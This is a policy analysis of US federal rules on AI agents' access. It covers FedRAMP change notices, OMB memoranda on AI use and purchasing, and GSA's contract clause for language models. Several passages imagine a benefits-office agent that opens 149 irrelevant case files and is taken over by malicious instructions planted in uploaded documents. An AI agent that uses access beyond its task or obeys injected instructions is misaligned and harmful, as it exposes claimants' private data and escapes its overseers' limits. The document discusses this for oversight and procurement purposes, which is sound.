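GPT-5.6 looks like an adaptive change under these rules, which were not yet mandatory for existing certificates in August. If the benefits office's vendor swapped in a new model, the office might hear about it two weeks later. By then, at 200 renewals a day, the agent would have handled 2,000 files with a model nobody at the office had tested.

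A new agent feature would more likely count as a transformative change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that the web version for government supports only chat mode, and OpenAI has announced plans to add its coding agent, Codex. Letting a chat service write and run code in an agency's repositories would affect federal data in a new way, so agencies should get about six weeks' warning. But the provider decides how to classify the change. It must record its reasoning and show FedRAMP the record on request, but FedRAMP recommends and does not require an outside review before a transformative change.

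None of this normally requires FedRAMP's approval. Under the earlier rules, providers had to give 30 days' notice before any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP argued in February 2026 that its newer process would get the latest capabilities to agencies without undue delay, while still requiring careful change management. Avoiding delay is a benefit, since a long wait can also leave agencies with an older, less secure product.

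FedRAMP's categories follow the data rather than the model's ability, which is a weakness. They treat a new model like the replacement of one managed database with a similar one. But a more capable model may use its permissions in ways the old one never tried, while a similar database with the same permissions will do much the same things as its predecessor. The agency may have accepted loose permissions because the old model couldn't do much with them. A new model is a good reason to review an agent's permissions, but the rules don't require a review.

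### Can an agency ask for more?

Despite the legal presumption of adequacy, agency heads may still find a "demonstrable need for additional security requirements" (Justia, *2023 U.S. Code*, 2023).

FedRAMP's rule AGU-AGC-NAR implements the presumption by barring agencies from requiring "additional information or materials" from a certified service beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies can still ask general questions or seek clarification.

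The rule's title, "No Additional Security Requirements", suggests a wider ban than its text contains. The May preview barred agencies from imposing additional security requirements on certified services without such a finding. The final version replaced those words with "information or materials" but kept the title.

M-24-15 also lets agencies require controls beyond the certified package when they have a demonstrable need, such as meeting specific legal requirements. The presumption does not override agency heads' responsibility for their agencies' security. An agency can also set the presumption aside if the package is "wholly or substantially deficient" for its purposes. If it then issues a new authorization, it must document what was missing.

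What the benefits office has to do therefore depends on what it wants:

- It can cut the agent to six permissions in its own database without any special finding. This is the office's own system, and FedRAMP's rules require it to configure the relevant settings in the vendor's product as well.
- It can ask the vendor to clarify how an existing setting limits the agent's tools.
- It needs a finding of demonstrable need to demand a document that FedRAMP doesn't require, such as a test report on how the agent handles malicious instructions.
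- It also needs a finding to make the vendor build an extra control, such as permissions that expire after each file.

The limit on information may also discourage new controls, because an agency has to know how a product works before it can show that something is missing.

The case for the rule starts with the delays that FedRAMP was created to end. Before the program, each agency vetted cloud services separately, sometimes interpreting the same requirement differently. A vendor that has to answer 20 questionnaires from 20 agencies will probably recover the cost through its prices, and small vendors may stay away. A shared approval is worth much less if every agency starts the review again. Even with the shared program, FedRAMP had approved only a little more than 350 services in 13 years by the start of fiscal year 2025, or about 27 a year, and final approval could take more than a year.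 GSA (2025) reported 114 approvals by July of that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total.

The case against the rule is stronger for agents than for ordinary cloud storage. Storage works much the same for every customer, so one assessment can cover most customers' questions. An agent's risks depend on what each agency connects to it, and a shared package can't cover every combination. The required finding is a modest obstacle because a delegate can make it, but a busy security office may decide it isn't worth the trouble. FedRAMP could fix much of this by requiring every provider to submit agent-specific evidence, such as a list of the agent's tools and the ways a customer can restrict them. Agencies would then have the information without making 20 separate requests.

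### How good are the reviews?

The reliability of the presumption of adequacy depends on the quality of the assessment behind it. The most detailed public evidence about that quality comes from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of office services for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, e-mails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

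The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions without getting what they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023. A new team tried again in 2024 but got through only two of the many services in the package. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, partly because refusal would have disrupted the agencies already using it. The approval came with a cover report warning of unknown risks.

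Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica it had provided comprehensive documentation and had never received the reviewers' negative summary. Its representative in the talks said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. A former reviewer said two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted they couldn't get enough information. One of them, Kratos, said it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet. GSA didn't answer questions about GCC High but said FedRAMP had made significant reforms since 2020.

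The investigation also found that Microsoft used engineers based in China, although the Justice Department allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. The written security plan Microsoft gave the department for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers. Justice officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting, according to a department employee. Microsoft says that it told department officials before 2020, and that it has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. ProPublica found the same practice in Microsoft's standard government cloud, which FedRAMP had approved at the moderate level. This is a more worrying failure than a missed setting in an agency's own database, because vendor access is the part of least privilege that FedRAMP should be best at checking.

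GCC High went through the older, document-based process, so its history is only indirect evidence about 20x. Automated results might have spared both sides years of argument over diagrams. But the provider builds the automated checks, which can only find what someone chose to measure. The provider also still pays the assessor. GSA says this creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations.

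FedRAMP has few people to catch what the assessors miss. ProPublica reported a staff of roughly two dozen and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while approvals reached record numbers. In a later article on lessons for AI, ProPublica quoted former employees who considered the program little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it now has stronger oversight and accountability.

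FedRAMP's purpose is also disputed. M-24-15 calls for an expert program that can "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. That division of work makes sense only if agencies have the staff to study the information, and ProPublica found that they often don't.

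AI products could become hard to refuse, as GCC High did, because thousands of employees may already depend on a service by the time a reviewer finds a serious problem. FedRAMP has said that products with limited pilot certificates are already widely used across government. Last year's federal deals offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents, and such low prices make it easy for a product to spread before anyone has studied its permissions.

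If a provider breaks the rules, FedRAMP can put it on a corrective action plan, which may require advance approval for significant changes. In the May preview, FedRAMP described its enforcement powers as minimal beyond requesting such corrections. An agency can withdraw its authorization to operate, though the Justice Department's experience shows how difficult that becomes once a product is widely used.

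Lying to the government carries heavier penalties. Prosecutors have charged a former employee of the consulting company Accenture with misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and its compliance with FedRAMP's standards. The former employee has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself, faces no charges. A vendor that disclosed an agent's excessive permissions would be much less likely to face such penalties, because its customers would have accepted those permissions.

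## White House memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI

A federal agency that decides how much access to give an AI agent must also follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's main instructions on AI are two memoranda of 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers how they buy it. A third memo, M-26-04, from December 2025, covers the accuracy and political neutrality of language models.

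None of the three memoranda mentions least privilege or limits which files, tools or accounts an AI system can use. They affect access indirectly, by requiring tests, monitoring and human oversight, and by leaving computer security to older rules. M-25-21 refers agencies to Circular A-130, the general policy on managing government information, which requires an official to authorize each system to operate. M-25-22 repeats that requirement for AI. The federal least-privilege control, AC-6, therefore applies to AI agents through the ordinary security process.

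The White House chose this arrangement deliberately. Its *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memoranda said accountability for AI would mirror the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. This avoids giving agencies two sets of security rules for one system, but it means AI agents are governed by a control that NIST has not yet adapted to them.

M-25-21 also defines the risks of AI narrowly. Its definition covers harm from the decisions and actions that AI influences, but not risks to the confidentiality of input data. It would cover a letter from the benefits office's agent that gave the wrong deadline. If the agent copied one claimant's file into another claimant's letter, the definition would mostly exclude the breach of confidentiality, although other parts of the memo require attention to privacy and security.

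Parts of M-25-21 encourage wider access. Agencies must remove barriers to AI and plan to supply it with good data, and a footnote recommends building the capacity to "maximize appropriate access to and sharing of" that data. The word "appropriate" allows for least privilege, but the memo gives managers more support for connecting an agent to another database than for removing a connection.

### Which uses are high-impact?

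The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The definition includes effects on privacy, access to government services, health, critical infrastructure and sensitive government information, and it applies whether or not a human oversees the AI's use.

Before an agency buys AI, M-25-22 requires it to identify foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, make an initial judgment about whether any will be high-impact. The agency then compares each use with 15 categories in M-25-21 that it must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. They include medical diagnosis, facial recognition in law enforcement, hiring, and continued eligibility for benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must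 explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can overrule that judgment at any time and must show it to OMB on request, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

The benefits office could argue either way about whether its agent's report is a principal basis for a decision. The agent only looks for missing documents, and a caseworker decides whether to renew the benefit. But if the caseworker stops a payment without opening the file, because the agent reported a missing pay slip, the report looks very much like a principal basis.

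An agent's permissions matter little in this test. An assistant that can read all 150 of a caseworker's files may not be covered by the high-impact rules because it only drafts internal notes, while a scoring program with read-only access to one table may be covered. The test makes sense for a policy about fair and accurate decisions, but it is an unreliable way to find the agents with the most dangerous access.

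Critics say the test is too narrow even for its own purpose. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Brookings Institution researcher Valerie Wirtschafter calls the "principal basis" standard extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

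Later guidance has used the flexibility the phrase allows. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### The seven minimum practices

An agency must apply seven practices to every high-impact use. The last column of the table shows how each practice might affect an AI agent's access, a subject M-25-21 doesn't discuss.

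| Practice | What the agency must do | Possible effect on an agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for realistic outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | Testers could try forbidden actions, such as sending a payment |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely effects, costs and review schedule, with an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | The stated purpose gives a basis for judging permissions |
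| Monitoring | Check for harm to performance and security | Reviewers could notice unusual file access |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | None directly |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | The agency could require approval for certain actions |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review, when appropriate | None |
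| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | None |

The impact assessment is probably the most useful of these for least privilege. It could curb overly broad task descriptions under AC-6, because it requires a written purpose and comments from a reviewer who had no part in developing the system. It also requires a summary of the data the AI uses in operation, which comes close to a list of what the agent can read. M-25-21 doesn't require a matching list of what the agent can change, send or delete, but an agency could add one on a single page.

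Testing is a less reliable check on access. When an agency can't examine the model or its code, M-25-21 lets it send the AI questions and observe the answers. This can reveal a wrong answer about a benefit rule, but it won't reveal that an agent has an unused permission to open new accounts unless the testers connect the agent's real tools and try to use them.

Human oversight takes staff that agencies may not have. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An agency in that position has a good reason to reduce its AI agents' permissions, since staff don't have to supervise actions that an agent can't take.

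### Deadlines, pilots and waivers

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the seven practices for their high-impact uses. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function, which is a harsher consequence than a failed AC-6 check brings. But enforcement stays within the executive branch. OMB can ask for evidence and hold periodic reviews. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant harmed by a non-compliant system can't rely on it.

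Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and must let people opt in or out when possible. A pilot agent connected to the live case database can leak as many files as a fully deployed one, and the exemption could cover many systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of reported uses with a known stage were pilots or had not yet reached deployment.

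A chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment specific to that system, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year. The agency must publish a summary, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to include information on waivers in their annual reporting.

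The Department of Homeland Security's directive, in effect since September 2026, is looser. The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the prohibitions on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent privacy review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still protect the seven practices, but they don't protect limits the department has added, which is what a rule on agents' permissions would currently be.

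### How well have agencies complied?

The best public evidence is the annual inventory of AI uses, which Congress has written into law. Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings and FedScoop put the increase at about 70% because they count more uses in 2024. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

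Brookings counted 445 of the 2025 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, agencies had put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the Biden administration's equivalent categories. Brookings could match a little over 200 of those earlier uses with entries in the new inventory. Agencies still classified 175 of them as high-impact and had downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop found another 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

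Even among deployed uses that kept the high-impact label, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about risk, according to Brookings. Outsiders can't check safeguards that an agency hasn't described, but a blank field doesn't prove that the agency skipped the work. Agencies also began publishing these inventories in January, before the April deadline.

When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Its article *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that the Labor, State and Veterans Affairs departments, NASA, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses or were still finishing the work, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists Homeland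 Security and Justice among the agencies that were behind. For an agency that can't comply, reclassifying a use is easier than waiving a practice, because the chief AI officer has to confirm a waiver every year, while a use that isn't high-impact needs none of the seven practices.

A case at the Small Business Administration shows how an AI use can go without the high-impact label. In September 2026, the agency's inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The agency had signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir to pilot a model for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, but left the pilot out of its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact and that managers disagreed, although the model might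 flag loans as fraudulent. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact. The agency has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but still has to show that it has carried them out.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared OMB's guidance as of January 2026 with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. It found that the guidance did not fully address eight of them.

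### How quickly a memo can disappear

M-25-21 and M-25-22 replaced two Biden administration memoranda, M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on purchasing. M-24-10 had lasted just over a year. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and OMB withdrew the memo in April, neither of which required a vote in Congress.

The new memoranda kept much of the old system, including chief AI officers, inventories, minimum practices and waivers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the new approach as similar in its elements but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. Under the Biden rules, agencies had to have safeguards in place by 1 December 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB gave 206 uses another year, and the new memo then moved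 the deadline to April 2026. An agency could therefore have run a risky system without the safeguards for 16 months past the original deadline without breaking a rule.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 provides some continuity across administrations by requiring OMB to issue guidance on AI, but each administration decides most of the content, including whether to have a rule on agents' permissions.

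### Other federal directives

By early July 2026, OMB had issued 15 memoranda in the fiscal year's series, and none of the titles on the White House list is about AI agents. M-26-14, issued in May, sets rules for logging cyber activity on federal systems and replaces a Biden-era memo on the same subject, according to CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*. It could still help, because good logs let an agency find out what an agent did with its access. An August memo made Login.gov the preferred way for people to sign in to public federal websites, according to FedScoop's *OMB issues anticipated memo enforcing Login-dot-gov use* (2026), but it covers the public's access rather than an agent's.

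The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more forceful tool in binding operational directives, which most civilian agencies must obey by law. CISA normally uses them for specific security problems, such as a known software flaw, and often sets short deadlines. A directive on AI agents could require those agencies to list their AI agents' accounts and remove unused permissions by a certain date. The joint American and allied advice on AI agents from May 2026 is not binding.

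Both April 2025 memoranda exclude national security systems. A separate presidential memo in June 2026 urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). That protection covers access to the models and does not address which data and systems the models can use.

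Also in June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare described this arrangement as licensing in practice. The framework pressures companies over when they release a model but does not affect the permissions an agency later gives it.

### Turning policy into contract terms

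OMB's policy affects vendors mainly through M-25-22. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. Where the law allows, these contracts must include terms on several subjects.

The strictest terms protect the government's data. A vendor may collect and keep agency information only when "reasonably necessary" for the contract's purposes. The contract must also permanently prohibit the vendor from using non-public agency data, or the AI's outputs, to train commercial or public models without the agency's explicit consent. These terms resemble least privilege because they tie access to a stated need, but they restrict the vendor. At the benefits office, they would stop the software company from keeping claimants' pay slips to improve its next product, but they wouldn't stop the office's AI agent from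 opening 149 irrelevant files.

Other contract terms could also help an agency control the agent. The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the AI regularly, for example every three or six months, and the vendor must provide the access and time for independent tests. The agency must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. A benefits office could use these rights to test whether the agent follows a malicious instruction planted in a test document.

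Agencies should also consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, and OMB encourages them to require vendors to restore the previous version if an update fails to meet performance standards. These terms could fix a weakness in FedRAMP's certification rules, which let a provider report a new model up to ten business days after adding it. But both terms are optional, and an agency has to ask for them before it signs the contract.

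M-25-22 has two exceptions that matter for agents. The first covers common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. An assistant inside an ordinary e-mail program might qualify, even if it can read the whole mailbox. The second covers AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while doing its work. A consulting firm's own agent could handle agency documents without the memorandum's terms. The agency can still require the firm to disclose its use of AI, and privacy rules still apply to personal information.

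Agencies are still learning how to use the memo. GAO reviewed AI purchasing at selected agencies and found that they were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their contracts. An office that negotiates a good limit on an agent's tools may therefore have no regular way to share the wording with other offices. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA has issued AI purchasing terms for new contracts, and that these terms don't have to wait for formal rulemaking.

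### A stronger penalty for biased answers

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) sets a much clearer penalty. It carries out an executive order requiring the language models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include terms on these principles, and agencies should make compliance material to the vendor's eligibility and payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency has grounds to terminate the contract for default.

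To judge compliance, an agency must request the model's acceptable use policy, summaries of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The agency can ask for more, such as the vendor's bias tests or the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. The required documents don't include a list of the tools the AI can operate or the permissions it needs.

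Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. These weaknesses would also matter for access limits, because a vendor's summary of its product can't show what permissions each agency has granted. Many agencies also buy through resellers, and M-26-04 acknowledges that the information available to those agencies depends on whether the original developer will cooperate.

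M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Until then, a vendor risks losing a contract for refusing to correct a model's political slant. OMB requires no similar term for a vendor that refuses to correct an agent's excessive permissions, but an agency can add one. Nothing in M-25-22 prevents the benefits office from attaching the agent's six permissions to the contract and making payment depend on the vendor keeping the agent within them.

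## The General Services Administration's contract clause for language models

The benefits office doesn't have to draft every contract term itself. GSA runs government-wide contracts that other agencies can order from, and in 2026 it wrote a standard clause, 552.239-7001, for language models sold through them. The clause tightly restricts what a vendor may do with government data, but does much less to limit what an AI agent may do inside a government system.

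GSA wrote three versions of the clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) dates the first to 6 March, when GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether GSA would use a class deviation or formal rulemaking. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, chose the deviation, and issued the final text in memo RGO-2026-01 at the end of September.

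The clause takes effect on 19 October 2026. Such changes apply to new solicitations and contracts from the effective date, according to an April issue of the same memo (GSA, 2026). Contracting officers, who sign for the government, decide whether to apply them to contracts already awarded. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to the Schedule. In *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) expected vendors to have 60 days to accept it. On that timetable, some vendors would not have to accept the clause until January 2027.

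| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Companies bound besides the main contractor | Every provider of the AI service | Four types of company, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
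| Notice of a breach of the clause | No general duty | 72 hours, for any known breach | 72 hours, for a material violation |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Limit on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage chosen for each contract | 25% of the affected order |

### Which purchases it covers

The final clause names agentic systems, along with chatbots, generative assistants and similar products. It applies when the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

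The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. Will reports that GSA's final text instead expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The clause would therefore probably cover an e-mail assistant that M-25-22 excludes as an ordinary commercial product.

But GSA loosened the clause for contractors' own tools. Jenner & Block had warned that the June draft could cover a consulting firm that used an outside model to prepare its reports. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that the obligations were disproportionate when a contractor's staff only used AI to draft, summarize or research. The final clause drops out of a contract automatically when the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems, unless the contracting officer decides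 otherwise.

That result is reasonable when a consultant is polishing a memo, but less so when the consultant's own agent reads claimants' files. The clause would protect those files if the benefits office bought the agent, but might not if the consultant did.

### Who at the vendor may see the data

The clause defines government data as what the government submits to the model and what the model produces. Like M-25-22, both drafts barred vendors from using this data to train models for other customers. They also barred vendors from using it to guide their marketing and strategy.

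The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came closest to least privilege in its rules on access by the vendor's staff. It required "eyes off" handling, under which people could review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The vendor had to log and justify each review, limit it to the "minimum necessary for system functionality", and let the government see the log.

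The June draft replaced this with automated controls. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list five:

- processing that involves no human review of content
- technical barriers that stop staff from viewing the data
- encryption that makes the data unreadable to them
- safeguards that let staff monitor and maintain the system without exposing content
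- audit logs that record activity without displaying the data.

Least privilege means granting the access a job needs, and some jobs require a person to read government data. These controls look stricter but may block that access. The Coalition, an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, found a contradiction for consulting contracts, where the contractor's staff must read the model's outputs to do the work, yet those outputs are government data. The Coalition also asked whether people could still review data for safety, abuse or quality.

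If a malicious instruction in an uploaded document takes over the benefits office's agent, someone at the vendor may need to read the document to learn what happened. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, raised a related concern that if "government data" is broad enough to include routine technical records, the rules on human access and deletion could make it harder for vendors to detect security incidents.

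The final clause lets companies that provide cloud hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services have government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The Business Software Alliance had complained that the June draft limited processing to a few defined roles and overlooked other service providers that routinely handle data. GSA added the "necessary" limit when it extended access to those providers.

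It is less clear how much of the June ban on human viewing survived. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, and Will's account of the final changes does not mention the five controls. A complete ban would be hard to combine with access for support staff, so GSA has probably relaxed it at least a little.

The phrase "only to the extent necessary" closely resembles the wording of AC-6, the federal least-privilege control. A broadly worded contract weakens this limit, just as a broad task description weakens AC-6. If the contract is to "operate and support an AI assistant", a vendor could claim that its engineers need permanent access to every conversation. A stricter reading would let one engineer open one conversation after a caseworker reports a fault. The agency can remove the ambiguity by specifying which support roles get access, for how long, and what the vendor must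 log.

### Does the clause limit the agent?

Suppose the benefits office buys its agent under the final clause and gives it all 40 of the caseworker's permissions, and the agent opens all 149 irrelevant case files. The files' contents have gone into the model, so they count as government data and the vendor must protect them. But opening the files doesn't violate any of the clause's data rules.

The clause's new title suggests the same priority. In June, GSA changed it from "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" to "Basic Safeguarding of Data Within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". Venable (2026) suspected that the change was mostly branding, because many provisions still imposed potentially onerous control over the system itself. Much of that control, though, concerned how vendors document, change and answer for their models rather than an agent's permissions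 in the customer's database.

The March draft could have encouraged wider access because it gave the government a right to integrate the AI with government systems "as necessary for any lawful Government purpose". Under that wording, an agency could have connected the AI to its case database, personnel records and payment system. The June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

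That narrower licence could help a little. If the order reads "check renewal applications for missing documents", connecting the payment system arguably goes beyond the order. But the vendor would have to enforce the limit, which would mean telling a paying customer to use the product less.

Both drafts also counted any "action produced by the LLM" as a data output. The government would therefore own the output when an agent sent a letter, but this definition does not address whether the agent should have been able to send it. The Business Software Alliance objected because many products choose actions from a fixed menu, and it feared that the government would own the menu.

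Other terms give an agency some help in controlling an agent. The March draft required a way for the government to oversee the AI and intervene. It also required a summary of the system's intermediate steps when it works as an agent. Jenner & Block reports that the June draft kept these requirements. At the benefits office, such a summary might show that the agent had opened 150 files to check one application, but only after it had opened them.

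The Business Software Alliance worried that vendors would have to build new logging systems or disclose proprietary reasoning. It asked GSA to require only records that let the government investigate, secure and troubleshoot its own use of the product. Those records would be enough for least privilege, because an assessor needs to know which files the agent opened and which tools it used but doesn't need an account of the model's reasoning.

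The final clause also lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The benefits office could use this right to test the agent's actions as well as its answers. When meeting the clause's requirements depends on how the customer sets up the model, the contractor must supply the guidance, documentation and technical capability needed to meet them. If the clause required narrow permissions, this duty would be a strong way to enforce them. It doesn't, so the office still has to write the agent's six permissions into the order.

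### Passing the terms to other companies

The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every provider of the AI service, including those with no subcontract. The June draft divided these providers into four groups: developers that train the model, operators that host it, integrators that configure it, and service providers that deliver the finished product. The contractor had to pass a separate set of terms to each group, or obtain a signed statement that the provider had met the requirements.

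Contractors said this was unrealistic. The Business Software Alliance wrote that the terms would have to "flow up" to model developers, over whom contractors usually have no leverage. According to the Coalition, the major model companies don't negotiate their standard terms or issue compliance statements for individual contracts. Three senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, also wrote to GSA about contractors' liability for AI companies that have no direct contract with the government.

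The government has a good answer to part of this. If a contractor can't get any commitment from the company running the model, that company will receive claimants' files without having promised the government anything. The contractor can choose another supplier. But if few suppliers will accept the rule, agencies may be left with worse products, or with contractors that sign promises they can't keep.

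The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those whose terms it accepts. This seems a better use of the government's buying power, because GSA has far more leverage than a small reseller and one negotiation could cover hundreds of contracts.

GSA instead narrowed which companies must accept the terms. In the final clause, the terms pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." There is little reason to make a developer promise to delete claimants' files if it only supplies a model that runs on the contractor's own servers and never sees those files.

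The principle works less well for agents, because a developer that never receives government data still influences how readily its model follows malicious instructions or picks a tool with more privileges than it needs. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. It shows compliance through subcontract terms, signed statements and records of its own checks. These are all documents, so an agency must test the agent to find out what it can actually do.

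GSA made a further concession on open-source AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that the June draft might exclude it. Contractors no longer have to extend the rules on foreign control to open-source components or to models whose design, weights, code and data are published. The exception doesn't cover models with only published weights.

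### When something goes wrong

The June draft required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause within 72 hours. The Coalition objected that this covered trivial paperwork errors. The final version requires notice only of a material violation. This should also help contracting officers, because a serious warning is easier to spot among fewer notices. But the vendor first judges which violations are material. An engineer reading claimants' files out of curiosity would probably count as a material violation, but an agent with 34 unnecessary permissions probably wouldn't unless the agency had added a term about such permissions.

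The rule most useful for agents requires the contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", increases bias, or makes the model less accurate or effective. If the vendor removed a step in which the agent asks for confirmation before adding a note to a case file, an agent handling 200 renewals a working day could process 1,000 before the office heard about the change.

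The seven-day rule requires faster notice than FedRAMP does for an adaptive change, and the clause concerns how the product behaves rather than where the data goes. However, the rule might not apply if a vendor adds a tool without weakening any existing guardrail.

The June draft would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, which would have caught more changes in advance. The Coalition replied that contractors often learn of model changes only when the developer publishes release notes. The same difficulty weakens the seven-day rule. The June deadline ran from the day the contractor identified the change, which could be well after the developer made it.

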